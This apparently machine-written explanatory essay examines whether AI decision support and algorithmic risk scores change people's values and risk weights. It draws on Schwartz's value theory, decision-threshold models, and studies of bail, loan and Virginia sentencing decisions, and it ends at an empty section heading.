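# Does using AI decision support change what people value and how they judge risk?

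## What would count as a change in values or risk judgement

Decision-support systems are programs that give a person a prediction, a recommendation or a list of considerations but leave the final choice to them. Judges read risk scores before they set bail, doctors see an algorithm's marks on a scan, and viewers scroll through ranked feeds. Many people now also ask chatbots for help with decisions. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to hold a conversation. Such help could make decisions more accurate, and it could also change what users care about, how much risk they will accept and which goals they put first. These effects are easy to confuse because better information and changed priorities can lead to the same choice.

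A nurse in Leeds might be offered a better-paid post at a London hospital when her partner wants to stay in Leeds. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks what she should weigh. The reply covers pay, housing, career, the relationship and the chance that the post will not last, and it leaves the decision to her. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) open *Deflecting the Value Compass* with a very similar case and point out that a reply can look balanced and still dwell on the career more than on the relationship. If the nurse meant to refuse the offer but accepts it after the conversation, several different things could explain the change.

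She may simply have learned that the London salary comes with a housing supplement. Her goals haven't changed, but she now sees better how to meet them. This is a capability gain, an improvement in information, accuracy or reasoning that doesn't change a person's goals or weights.

She may have revised her risk estimate, meaning how likely she thinks a bad outcome is. Suppose she thought there was a 30% chance that the hospital would cut the post within a year, and now thinks there is a 15% chance. If 15% is nearer the truth, this is also a capability gain. If the chatbot got the figure wrong, she is worse informed than before, but a factual mistake is not a change in values either.

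If the nurse's estimate instead stays at 30% but she minds the risk less, her risk weight has changed. Risk weight is how much a given risk estimate counts against other considerations when she decides. Risk attitude is broader and refers to a person's general willingness to accept uncertain outcomes across many decisions, from investing to travelling on mountain roads. The nurse could become more relaxed about losing this job while staying as cautious as before about everything else.

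The conversation may also have made her career weigh more heavily in her thinking for an afternoon. Her active value priorities, the values that affect a particular judgement when she makes it, would then differ from her value hierarchy, the relative importance she gives to broad goals such as security, achievement or helping others. Rahman and colleagues build their study on this distinction. On their account, the hierarchy usually changes slowly, over years, while active priorities change with context and are especially good predictors of the choice a person makes at that moment. A temporary shift can still matter a great deal, because if she signs the contract that afternoon, she will be bound by it long after her priorities have shifted back.

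Value drift is the name used here for a lasting change in goals or weights that comes from using a system and that no capability gain explains. The term does not imply that the change is bad. A nurse who came, after a year of such conversations, to care more about her patients and less about her title would have drifted too. Three neighbouring terms describe things that can occur with or without drift:

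- Carry-over is any effect of using a system that is still visible when the person later decides without it. A skill she picked up from the chatbot would count.
- Preference shaping is a change in what people want that results from what a system shows or says to them, whether or not anyone intended it.
- Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it fails to flag, against other available evidence. If the chatbot recommends London and she goes, although the letter on her table states that the funding ends in March, she still wants a secure job. She has just chosen badly by her own lights.

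### Values, attitudes and Schwartz's circle

Most psychological research on values uses a theory that Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, put forward in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) describes basic values as "trans-situational goals", which are aims that people hold across situations, rank by importance and use to guide their lives. Attitudes are narrower because each concerns a particular object, such as a nurse's opinion of London or of fixed-term contracts. Achievement is a value because it affects which job she takes, how she spends her evenings and whom she admires. A chatbot could improve her opinion of London with two facts about commuting without changing her values.

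People differ in how they rank the values, since almost everybody cares about all of them to some degree. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, stresses that nearly any action touches more than one value, so the trade-off between them guides behaviour. A change in values is therefore a change in their relative importance, and the nurse's values could change without her ceasing to care about her partner. Schwartz adds that values seldom affect everyday decisions consciously, and that people notice them mainly when an action brings two values they cherish into conflict. If he is right, asking users whether a system has changed their values is a poor way to find out.

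The theory has ten values, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Values | What they aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought and action; excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Success by social standards; status and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety and stability; restraint towards others and their norms; respect for inherited customs |
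| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of people close to oneself; the welfare of all people and of nature |

The tenth value, hedonism (pleasure for oneself), shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz arranges all ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, and a person can often pursue them in a single act. Values on opposite sides conflict, so openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. The London offer involves both conflicts, setting achievement against benevolence towards the partner and stimulation against the security of a settled life. Openness to change and self-enhancement form the half of the circle with a personal focus, because they concern a person's own interests, while conservation and self-transcendence form the half with a social focus, because they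 concern relations with others.

The boundaries between the ten values are drawn for convenience. Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle to the continuum of colours, which can be divided into more or fewer named bands. They divided the circle into 19 narrower values and tested these on 6,059 people in ten countries. For studying AI, the order of the values around the circle is more useful than their exact number, because it predicts what a real shift should look like. If a system makes achievement more important to its users, power should tend to become more important too, while benevolence and universalism become less important. Changes scattered around the circle would look more like noise.

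### The threshold for acting on a risk

Risk weights can be defined more exactly, using a model from medicine. Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a sore throat who may have a streptococcal infection. According to *How do physicians decide to treat*, the doctor has to estimate the probability of infection and then judge whether the benefit of an antibiotic outweighs its harm. At some probability, treating and not treating are equally good, and the doctor should treat only if the probability of infection is higher than that. Pauker and Kassirer turned this into a formula, now known as the threshold model.

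Let *p* be the estimated probability of the bad outcome, and let "acting" mean taking a precaution against it. There are two ways to go wrong. The person can act when nothing bad was coming, at the cost of a needless action, or fail to act when it was, at the cost of a missed case. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a needless action. Not acting has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a missed case. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

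*p*\* = cost of a needless action / (cost of a needless action + cost of a missed case)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the net harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease and *B* is the net benefit of treating one who does. Multiplying top and bottom by *H* gives the equivalent form *H* / (*H* + *B*).

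For the nurse, the bad outcome is that the hospital cuts the post within a year, and the precaution is to refuse the offer. Suppose she rates refusing a post that would have lasted as 1 unit of harm, and moving to London and losing the job as 4. Her threshold for refusing is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. She puts the risk at 30%, so she refuses. A colleague with the same offer and the same estimate considers the two mistakes equally bad. The colleague's threshold is therefore 50%, so the colleague accepts, although neither of them has a fact wrong.

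Now the chatbot finds the hospital's staffing record, and the nurse corrects her estimate from 30% to 15%. That is below 20%, so she accepts as well. She still thinks losing the job would be four times as bad as missing the opportunity.

| Situation | Estimated risk | Costs, needless to missed | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse at first | 30% | 1 to 4 | 20% | Refuses |
| Estimate corrected | 15% | 1 to 4 | 20% | Accepts |
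| Weights changed instead | 30% | 1 to 1 | 50% | Accepts |
| Weights changed a little | 30% | 1 to 3 | 25% | Refuses |

Someone who saw only the decision could not tell the second row from the third, although one is a capability gain and the other is a change in what she considers important. In the last row, her weights have changed but her choice has not, so an unchanged decision does not prove that values are unchanged. To separate these cases, a researcher needs a record of what people believed as well as what they chose.

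With such a record, one can use the formula to calculate the weights from a threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a patient who chooses treatment at a 5% risk of disease. For this patient, leaving the disease untreated would be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment (0.95 divided by 0.05).

The inference depends on how good the model is, though. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that people often violate the expected-utility theory behind it, and that its thresholds have often looked implausibly far from what doctors do. They suspect this is partly because the original model left out how the individual patient values the outcomes, so they add a multiplier for how bad the harms of treatment are relative to those of the disease. As an invented example, suppose a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients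 and halves a 20% risk of serious harm from clots. A patient who considers a bleed and a clot equally bad has a threshold of 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.20), or 20%. If the patient considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, the threshold rises to 40%, even though the medical facts are the same.

The model also works only if the probability of an outcome and its badness are separate inputs. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, because the event is then counted twice. The two are also easy to confuse in ordinary language. When the nurse calls the move "very risky", she may mean that it will probably go wrong or that it would be dreadful if it did. A study that asks people only how risky something seems will mix their risk estimates with their risk weights.

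### How much people change without AI

People's values and willingness to take risks change even without AI, and the instruments that measure them are noisy. A study has to distinguish an effect of AI from ordinary change and measurement noise.

The best long-run figures on values come from a Dutch study, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), which followed 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. For each value, the study ranked participants by how important they found it and measured how stable the ranking was, with a correlation of 1 meaning that everyone kept their place and 0 meaning that the earlier ranking did not predict the later one. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. If most of the changes in rank had reflected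 real changes in values, the correlation should have fallen much further over 12 years, so a good part of them probably came from people answering the same question a little differently on another day.

Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked the values in 2008 and in 2020. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.61, but it was 0.48 among Millennials, the youngest group, and 0.64 among Baby-boomers. If the AI users in a study are younger than the non-users, their values will therefore change more over the years even if AI has no effect, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of AI. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that values people consider highly important are much more stable than those they rate lower.

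Correlations show whether people changed rank within a group, but not how far the whole group moved. The effect size *d* measures that movement by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, tracked 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. On a nine-point scale, the importance of conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16, and that of self-transcendence from 6.19 to 6.41. Using the standard deviations from the first survey, those are shifts of roughly 0.4 and 0.2. The group is unusual, but the figures give a sense of how much 18 years of work, marriage and children can change people's values.

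Risk attitude is harder to measure, because the usual methods give inconsistent results. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day on 39 measures. Some were questionnaires ("Are you generally a risk-taking person?"). Others were tasks, mostly with real money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst. A third set consisted of questions about how often participants smoked, drank, gambled or took other real risks. The average correlation was close to zero both between the questionnaires and the tasks (0.06) and among the tasks themselves (0.08).

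When 109 of the participants were retested six months later, the average retest correlation was 0.68 for the questionnaires and 0.46 for the tasks. Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a single score for whatever all the measures had in common, which had a retest correlation of 0.85. So there seems to be a stable trait of risk preference, which shows up in what people report about themselves but explains little or nothing of how they behave in a laboratory lottery.

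Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. They estimated reliability at 0.61 for questionnaires and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, so about three quarters of the differences between people on a typical task are random error. The average correlation between any two measures was 0.17. How well two measures agreed depended far more on whether they were of the same type and covered the same area of life than on their reliability, which accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement.

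If one person gambles more in a lottery task after a month of using a chatbot, that is very weak evidence that their attitude to risk has changed, because people's scores on such tasks vary anyway. A randomised comparison of large groups can average out this variation, but a difference in lottery choices alone would still not establish a change in risk attitude. Answers to the questionnaires, and preferably real behaviour, would have to change as well.

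Researchers have also tried to change people's values on purpose. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 such experiments from 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019. Reported values generally changed by small to medium amounts. In one of the more heavy-handed experiments, students ranked their values, saw a made-up ranking supposedly from their peers, and then wrote about why those peers might regard the top value so highly. The target values rose and those opposite them on the circle fell, as Schwartz's theory predicts.

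Other methods were surprisingly minimal. Viewing ten pictures of Western culture raised the personal-focus values of students in China (*d* = 0.40), and viewing ten pictures of Chinese culture raised their social-focus values (*d* = 0.43). In another set of experiments, participants rated self-transcendence values more highly after listing reasons why those values were or were not important to them. If reasoning about a value can change how people rate it, a study testing a chatbot as a thinking partner needs a comparison group that thinks just as hard about the same dilemma without the chatbot.

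A more elaborate intervention took 30 minutes. Students read about the benefits of caring for others, recalled a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel that benevolence matters. Their self-transcendence values rose by *d* = 0.53, more than any shift the German activists showed over 18 years. Half an hour probably didn't change the students more deeply than 18 years changed the activists. More likely, the questionnaire picked up priorities that were still active straight after the task, perhaps along with some wish to please the researchers. Russo and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, in which a cue activates a value in memory and people who rate their values at that moment rate it higher than they otherwise would have.

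That reading does not explain a later experiment with 58 students, which still found an effect of 0.43 four weeks after the same intervention. The only other long follow-up among the 25 came after three months, when the increase had lasted for just three values: protection of the environment, social justice and social order. Most participants across the review were undergraduates, and Russo and colleagues caution that experiments that did not change values may have gone unpublished. They regard the question of long-lasting change as unresolved. Value drift is lasting by definition, so establishing it requires a later measurement, which nearly all of these experiments lacked.

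## Risk scores in simulated bail and loan decisions

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a risk score changes how much weight people give to risk or only their estimates of it. In their online experiment, 1,040 American laypeople played a judge deciding on bail, and 1,100 played an official deciding on government home-improvement loans.

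Bail and loan decisions both involve a trade-off. When a US court jails a defendant until trial, it prevents missed court dates and new offences, but it also takes away the liberty of someone who hasn't been convicted. A government lender wants its money back, but its loans are meant to help low-income households who can't get affordable credit from a bank. A risk score covers only one side of each trade-off. Supporters usually assume that scores will help officials estimate risk better without changing how they weigh it. Green and Chen suspected that seeing a score would also make people more concerned to avoid the risk.

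### Why decisions alone are not enough

Green and Chen discuss two earlier experiments that suggested this. Sonja Starr (2014) found that 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they saw a risk assessment. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) found that a risk assessment made 340 judges more likely to lock up a poor defendant in a simulated case and less likely to lock up a well-off one. In both experiments, the assessment may have made people care more about risk, or it may only have changed their estimate of each defendant's risk.

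Court records leave the same question open. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) warn that researchers cannot easily infer a judge's prediction from the sentence, because judges also consider retribution and deterrence. Green and Chen's earlier study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), had the opposite problem because participants predicted risk but did not make decisions.

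Green and Chen had some participants estimate risk and others make decisions. Asking each participant for both would have made everyone think about risk, with or without a score, and could have hidden the effect they were looking for. In each setting, half the participants saw the score and half did not. Within each half, about three quarters made yes-or-no decisions on 30 cases, while the rest estimated the risk in 40 cases, in steps of ten percentage points.

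The cases came from real records of 300 defendants and 300 borrowers. A machine-learning model produced the risk scores and was about as accurate as the tools that courts and lenders use. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, it would score the first higher about two times in three. Participants saw the score as a percentage, rounded to the nearest ten, with no advice on what to decide. All participants first read a tutorial on what matters in such decisions, including considerations other than risk.

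For each case, Green and Chen averaged the estimates of the people who predicted risk, about 18 with the score and 18 without. They treated each average as the risk that deciders in the same condition perceived, and the whole result depends on this assumption. For example, if unaided predictors put a defendant's risk at 40% on average, Green and Chen assume that unaided deciders also saw a 40% risk.

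### The regression

The analysis asks whether people who perceive the same risk make the same decision with and without a score. "Rejection" here stands for either jailing a defendant or refusing a loan, and the odds of rejection are its probability divided by the probability of the kinder decision. Green and Chen fitted this equation:

log(odds of rejection) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*S* + *b*₃(*R* × *S*) + adjustments

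*R* is perceived risk in units of ten points, and *S* is 1 for participants who saw the score and 0 for the others. The adjustments account for differences in how harsh participants were, for cases rejected more often than their risk explains, and for how far through the 30 cases the participant was.

The coefficient *b*₁ gives the effect of perceived risk on unaided decisions. If the score changes only people's estimates of risk, it affects decisions only through *R*, and *b*₂ and *b*₃ should both be zero. A positive *b*₂ would mean that people who see the score reject more often at the same perceived risk. A positive *b*₃ would mean that each extra ten points of perceived risk affects their decisions more.

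### Better estimates, unexpected decisions

The score improved participants' estimates. In the loan setting, average perceived risk fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, much closer to the 15.3% of these borrowers who had defaulted. In the bail setting, the estimates needed less correction, and average perceived risk fell only from 40.6% to 38.9%.

With unchanged weights, such a large drop should have led to many more loans, but participants rejected 22.1% of applications without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the bail setting, the detention rate fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.1%.

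The fitted curves give the probability of rejection for cases with the same perceived risk:

| Perceived risk | Jailed, no score | Jailed, with score | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the bail setting, detention decisions depended more strongly on perceived risk when participants saw the score. Ten extra points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. For a defendant with a 50% chance of detention, ten more points would raise that chance to about 65% without the score and about 71% with it. Participants who saw the score detained defendants they considered low-risk less often, and those they considered high-risk more often, than participants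 who did not see it.

With the score, the loan curve kept nearly the same slope but moved upwards, so the odds of rejection were about twice as high at a given perceived risk. Participants became more likely to refuse than to lend at a perceived risk of about 69% without the score and about 52% with it. By the threshold formula, they acted without the score as if turning away a good borrower were roughly twice as bad as lending to one who defaults, and with it as if the two mistakes were about equally bad. The 69% and 52% figures are extrapolations, since 97% of the estimates made with the score were at or below 46%.

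Green and Chen then used simulations to estimate how much the altered curves mattered. They applied the fitted equations to more than 4,000 further cases in each setting, pairing the estimates of people who saw the score with the decision rule of people who didn't. This shows what would happen if a score changed people's estimates of risk but not their decision rule.

In that simulated world, loan refusals fell from 22.2% to 14.9%. When the decision rule changed as well, refusals rose to 23.2%. Green and Chen attribute the 8.3-point difference to greater risk aversion. In the bail setting, the new decision rule reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, widening the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

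Participants reported no such change in their priorities. After the task, they divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much a judge or loan official should value each. In the loan setting, the applicant's likelihood of paying got 41.0 points from those who had not seen the score and 39.3 from those who had. Equity got 21.5 and 22.6, respectively. None of the eight comparisons across the two settings differed significantly. On a separate question, people who had seen the score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk (*d* = 0.21 for bail and 0.23 for loans).

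If Green and Chen are right about the decisions, self-reports alone would not have revealed the shift, and might even have suggested that the score made people care less about risk. This gap between decisions and self-reports would fit Schwartz's view that values seldom affect everyday decisions consciously. But participants would have given the same answers if their priorities had never changed, so it is important to know whether something else could have moved the curves.

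### Did the weights really change?

People judging the same case estimate its risk differently. Suppose everyone detains defendants whose risk they put above 45%, and their estimates for one defendant average 60%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. About 75% of people will detain, because the other quarter put the risk below 45%. If seeing the same risk score brings their estimates closer together, reducing the standard deviation to 15 points without changing the average, 84% will detain. For a defendant with an average estimate of 30%, the same change cuts detention from about 25% to 16%. Detention rates now rise more steeply with estimated risk, although nobody's threshold has changed.

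The bail results closely resemble this pattern. The intercept and slope of the curve both grew by a factor of about 1.4, so the point at which detention became more likely than release moved only from about 46% perceived risk to 45%. A real change could produce the same pattern if participants gave risk more weight relative to other features of the case, such as the charge or the defendant's age. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Green and Chen report that estimates for the same case had an average standard deviation of about 22 points, but they don't give separate figures for people with and without the score.

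The loan results count against clustering as the full explanation, because a score should have pulled estimates together in that setting too, yet the slope barely changed.

In an appendix on alternative explanations, Green and Chen consider whether the score made people more confident in their estimates, which is the closest the appendix comes to discussing clustering. They reject this explanation because participants did not rate themselves as more confident, and because loan refusals rose at every level of risk. Neither point rules out clustering, since a group can agree more closely without anyone in it feeling surer. They also argue that greater confidence would have the same effect as greater concern about risk, because either way risk would decide more cases. That is true for the defendant, but the difference is crucial to the question of values, because people who apply an unchanged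 threshold more consistently have gained capability, not changed their values.

The loan result has a different weakness because the score may have changed predictors' estimates more than deciders'. Predictors had some reason to respond more to the score, since they could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy while deciders got a flat fee. In the appendix, Green and Chen dismiss the possibility that this difference in estimates explains the result. Almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell were rejected more often when deciders saw the score, and Green and Chen find it implausible that the same score lowered predictors' estimates and raised deciders'.

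This reply is weaker than it looks, because chance alone could explain why 52% of applicants' rejection rates fell. Each rate rests on roughly 40 decisions per condition, so even if deciders ignored the score, random variation would make about half the rates rise and half fall.

The score seems to have affected which applicants people rejected, but not how many. The more an applicant's perceived risk rose or fell relative to the other applicants', the more that applicant's rejection rate tended to move in the same direction. People would behave like this if they had a rough quota in mind. Someone who feels that about seven in 30 applications should fail will look for the worst seven, whether the typical risk is 38% or 24%.

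The published coefficients are surprisingly close to what a quota would produce, with participants refusing a fixed share of applicants. With the score, participants refused 18.8% of applicants at a perceived risk of 30%. Without it, the coefficients imply the same refusal rate at a perceived risk of about 45%. That 15-point gap is close to the average drop in perceived risk, which was 14 points. Starting from perceived risks of 10% and 40% with the score, the gaps are 13 and 16 points. Either participants kept refusing about the same share of applicants, or they became more averse to risk by almost exactly enough to offset the drop in perceived risk, which would be a bigger coincidence.

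If participants were working to a quota, the threshold model would also describe them badly, since they would be ranking applicants instead of comparing each one with a fixed percentage. But ranking would have been difficult, because participants worked through the cases in sequence and could only have guessed from the early ones what a bad applicant looked like. Still, limits on how many cases someone can flag are familiar in this field, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes a capacity threshold in its simulations of judges. Green and Chen's appendix doesn't discuss quotas.

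The paper argues convincingly that the score did not merely add noise, since random noise would not make decisions change with perceived risk. It also considers whether participants came to value the benefits of lending less, rather than minding defaults more. Only the ratio of the two costs matters in the threshold formula, so this would still count as a changed weight, unless participants' factual beliefs had changed and they thought the loans did less good.

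The experiment is therefore good evidence that better estimates need not lead to the decisions one would expect from them. It is at most suggestive evidence of changed weights, and the simulated effects of 1.9 and 8.3 points are no more reliable than the curves they are based on. The experiment also could not have detected lasting change. Participants took about 19 minutes, and each saw scores on every case or on none. There was no follow-up, so nobody who had used the score decided again without it. Green and Chen themselves interpret the result as a change in participants' active value priorities while the score was in front of them.

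### Replications and professionals

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Green and Chen ran a smaller version of the bail task twice, with 240 participants in December 2019 and 250 in May 2020, to check whether the pandemic had changed people's behaviour. Average detention rates for the same 100 defendants correlated at 0.97 between the two trials, and the relation between perceived risk and detention did not differ noticeably. The behaviour therefore seems reliable, but both trials used other people's estimates to measure perceived risk, so they cannot distinguish between the rival explanations.

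Laypeople with nothing at stake may also respond differently from professionals. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective US university, where admissions officers saw an algorithmic score beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers built two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which model's score to display. Their scores differed for 14,305 applicants, by two deciles on average. Displaying the higher score raised these applicants' chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). The data are still compatible with an effect of about one percentage point, which is not trivial when only about 4% of these applicants were admitted.

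Lee and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that officers simply deferred to the score. But because every application included a score, the result can't show whether having one changes what officers weigh.

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomised whether child-protection supervisors in Northampton County received a risk score with the usual records, across 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not widen. The pattern resembles the steeper bail curve, but supervisors may simply have learned which children were in most danger.

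In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and particular risk factors. This selective attention could make decisions differ more between high-risk and low-risk families even if no one cared more about risk.

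*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, at least partly because of errors in how the radiologists formed their estimates. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. A professional who responds to a score this way may hold a very different risk estimate from the one on the screen, so the displayed score is not a reliable measure of what the professional believes.

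The clearest evidence of a change in professionals' decisions comes from Kentucky, where bail judges already had algorithmic risk levels when a June 2011 policy added recommendations against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) estimates that this advice increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases just below the high-risk cut-off, although the calculation of risk had not changed. The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so Albright estimated how often they had already been using them (in about 80% of cases) and adjusted the result accordingly.

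Albright's explanation is liability. A judge who releases someone against advice takes all the blame if things go wrong, whereas a judge who follows a recommendation can share it with whoever designed the policy. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, express a similar idea as an extra term in the threshold formula. If the algorithm recommends detention, a judge who releases the defendant and turns out to be wrong pays the ordinary cost of that mistake plus a penalty for having ignored the advice:

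*p*\* = cost of needless detention / (cost of needless detention + cost of a wrong release + penalty)

With both ordinary costs at 1 and no penalty, the judge detains above a 50% risk. A penalty of 1 lowers the threshold to 33%. McLaughlin and Spiess call this a change in preferences, and in the formula it is one, since the judge now detains people at risk levels that previously led to release. But the judge may care as much as before about liberty and public safety, and may return to the old threshold once there is no recommendation to be blamed for ignoring.

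## Virginia judges and sentencing risk scores

The laypeople in Green and Chen's experiment may have given risk more weight when they saw a score, but the experiment was only a brief simulation. Judges in Virginia began receiving risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019; revised 2024) examined how sentences and reoffending changed afterwards.

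In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state also set out to divert a quarter of its nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. A new Sentencing Commission designed a risk score to select them, piloted it in six court circuits and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002. The score applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommended jail or prison.

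A probation officer or prosecutor calculates the score from a checklist, adding up points for age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. The Commission set the points by studying which of 1,500 nonviolent offenders were convicted of a new felony within three years. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the nine added for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. If the total is below a cut-off, a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is ticked on the judge's cover sheet, and the judge can choose probation or a shorter jail term without departing from the guidelines. The total is further back in the paperwork. It ranks defendants against each other but doesn't give a probability of reoffending.

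### Two comparisons

Stevenson and Doleac's first method, regression discontinuity, compares defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. A single point makes little difference to a person's actual risk, but it decides whether the box is ticked. They fitted this equation:

sentence = *a* + *b*₁ × score + *b*₂ × above + *b*₃ × (score × above) + adjustments

The score is shifted so that the cut-off is zero, and "above" is 1 for defendants who miss the recommendation. The coefficient *b*₂ is the jump in sentences at the cut-off, after accounting for their gradual rise with risk. The method would fail if officials adjusted scores to put favoured defendants below the cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this, since age, recent convictions and the guideline sentence did not jump there.

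Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the box affected sentencing, although judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases where it was ticked.

This comparison can't show what the reform did overall, because judges might have become stricter above the line as well as more lenient below it. For that, Stevenson and Doleac used a difference-in-differences design, which compares eligible and ineligible defendants before and after adoption:

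effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before)

Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected all defendants at once, such as a general shift towards harsher sentencing. The method assumes that outcomes for the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the reform, and their trends before the reform gave no reason to doubt this.

The policy was meant to reduce incarceration, but it changed who went to prison with little change in the total number. Judges sentenced low-scoring defendants more leniently, but they evidently also treated an unticked box as a signal and sentenced high-scoring defendants more harshly, which offset the reduction.

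Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending in Virginia, even though sending riskier people to prison in place of less risky ones should have reduced crime. An earlier simulation of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people.

The main figures hold up fairly well in the published version. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in the *Online Appendix* to that article, report these estimates:

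| Result | 2019 working paper | Appendix to the 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in sentence length at the cut-off | About 23% | About 23%, but imprecise |
| Net change in incarceration | None detected | +1.0 point, not significant |
| Net change in new felony convictions within three years | About +1 point | +0.8 points, not significant |
| Change in incarceration of under-23s relative to older defendants | +4 points | +4 to +5 points |
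| The same, if judges had always followed the score | +15 points | +8 to +16 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the jump in sentences runs from roughly 2% to 45%, so the size of the jump is uncertain. The estimate for incarceration is much more precise, and a fall of more than about one point is unlikely.

### Leniency towards the young

One reason for the disappointing results is that the score wasn't very accurate. When comparing a defendant who reoffended with one who didn't, it ranked the reoffender as riskier only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more elaborate model that Stevenson and Doleac built from the same records and some additional data reached only 59%.

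The other reason they give is that judges had aims besides preventing crime. Young people reoffend more, so a court that wanted only to lock up the riskiest defendants would imprison many of them. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider immature people less to blame.

Judges continued to treat young defendants more leniently when they could see the risk score. In the published version's appendix, defendants under 23 received sentences nearly a quarter shorter than older defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. The reform still hurt young defendants by raising their chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have hurt them far more if judges had complied fully.

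How far the simulated figure exceeds the actual change depends on how "full compliance" is defined. The 2019 simulation got 15 points by assuming that every low-scoring defendant avoided jail and prison and that all the others received the sentence predicted from their score and guidelines. The appendix has four versions. In one, low-scoring defendants who faced prison get a year in jail instead of going free, judges sentence the rest as they actually did, and the gap is about 8 points. Every version gives a larger figure than the actual change, though the smallest is not dramatically larger.

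Stevenson and Doleac (2024) are right to be cautious in calling the pattern "suggestive of alternative objectives", because judges could have shown the same leniency if they had underestimated how often young people reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac think this unlikely given the long legal tradition, which is a good argument but comes from outside the data.

Some of the priorities that judges preserved were harder to defend than leniency towards teenagers. Black defendants received sentences roughly 12% longer than other defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Among the judges who responded most to the score, racial disparities grew after its adoption.

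### Declining use

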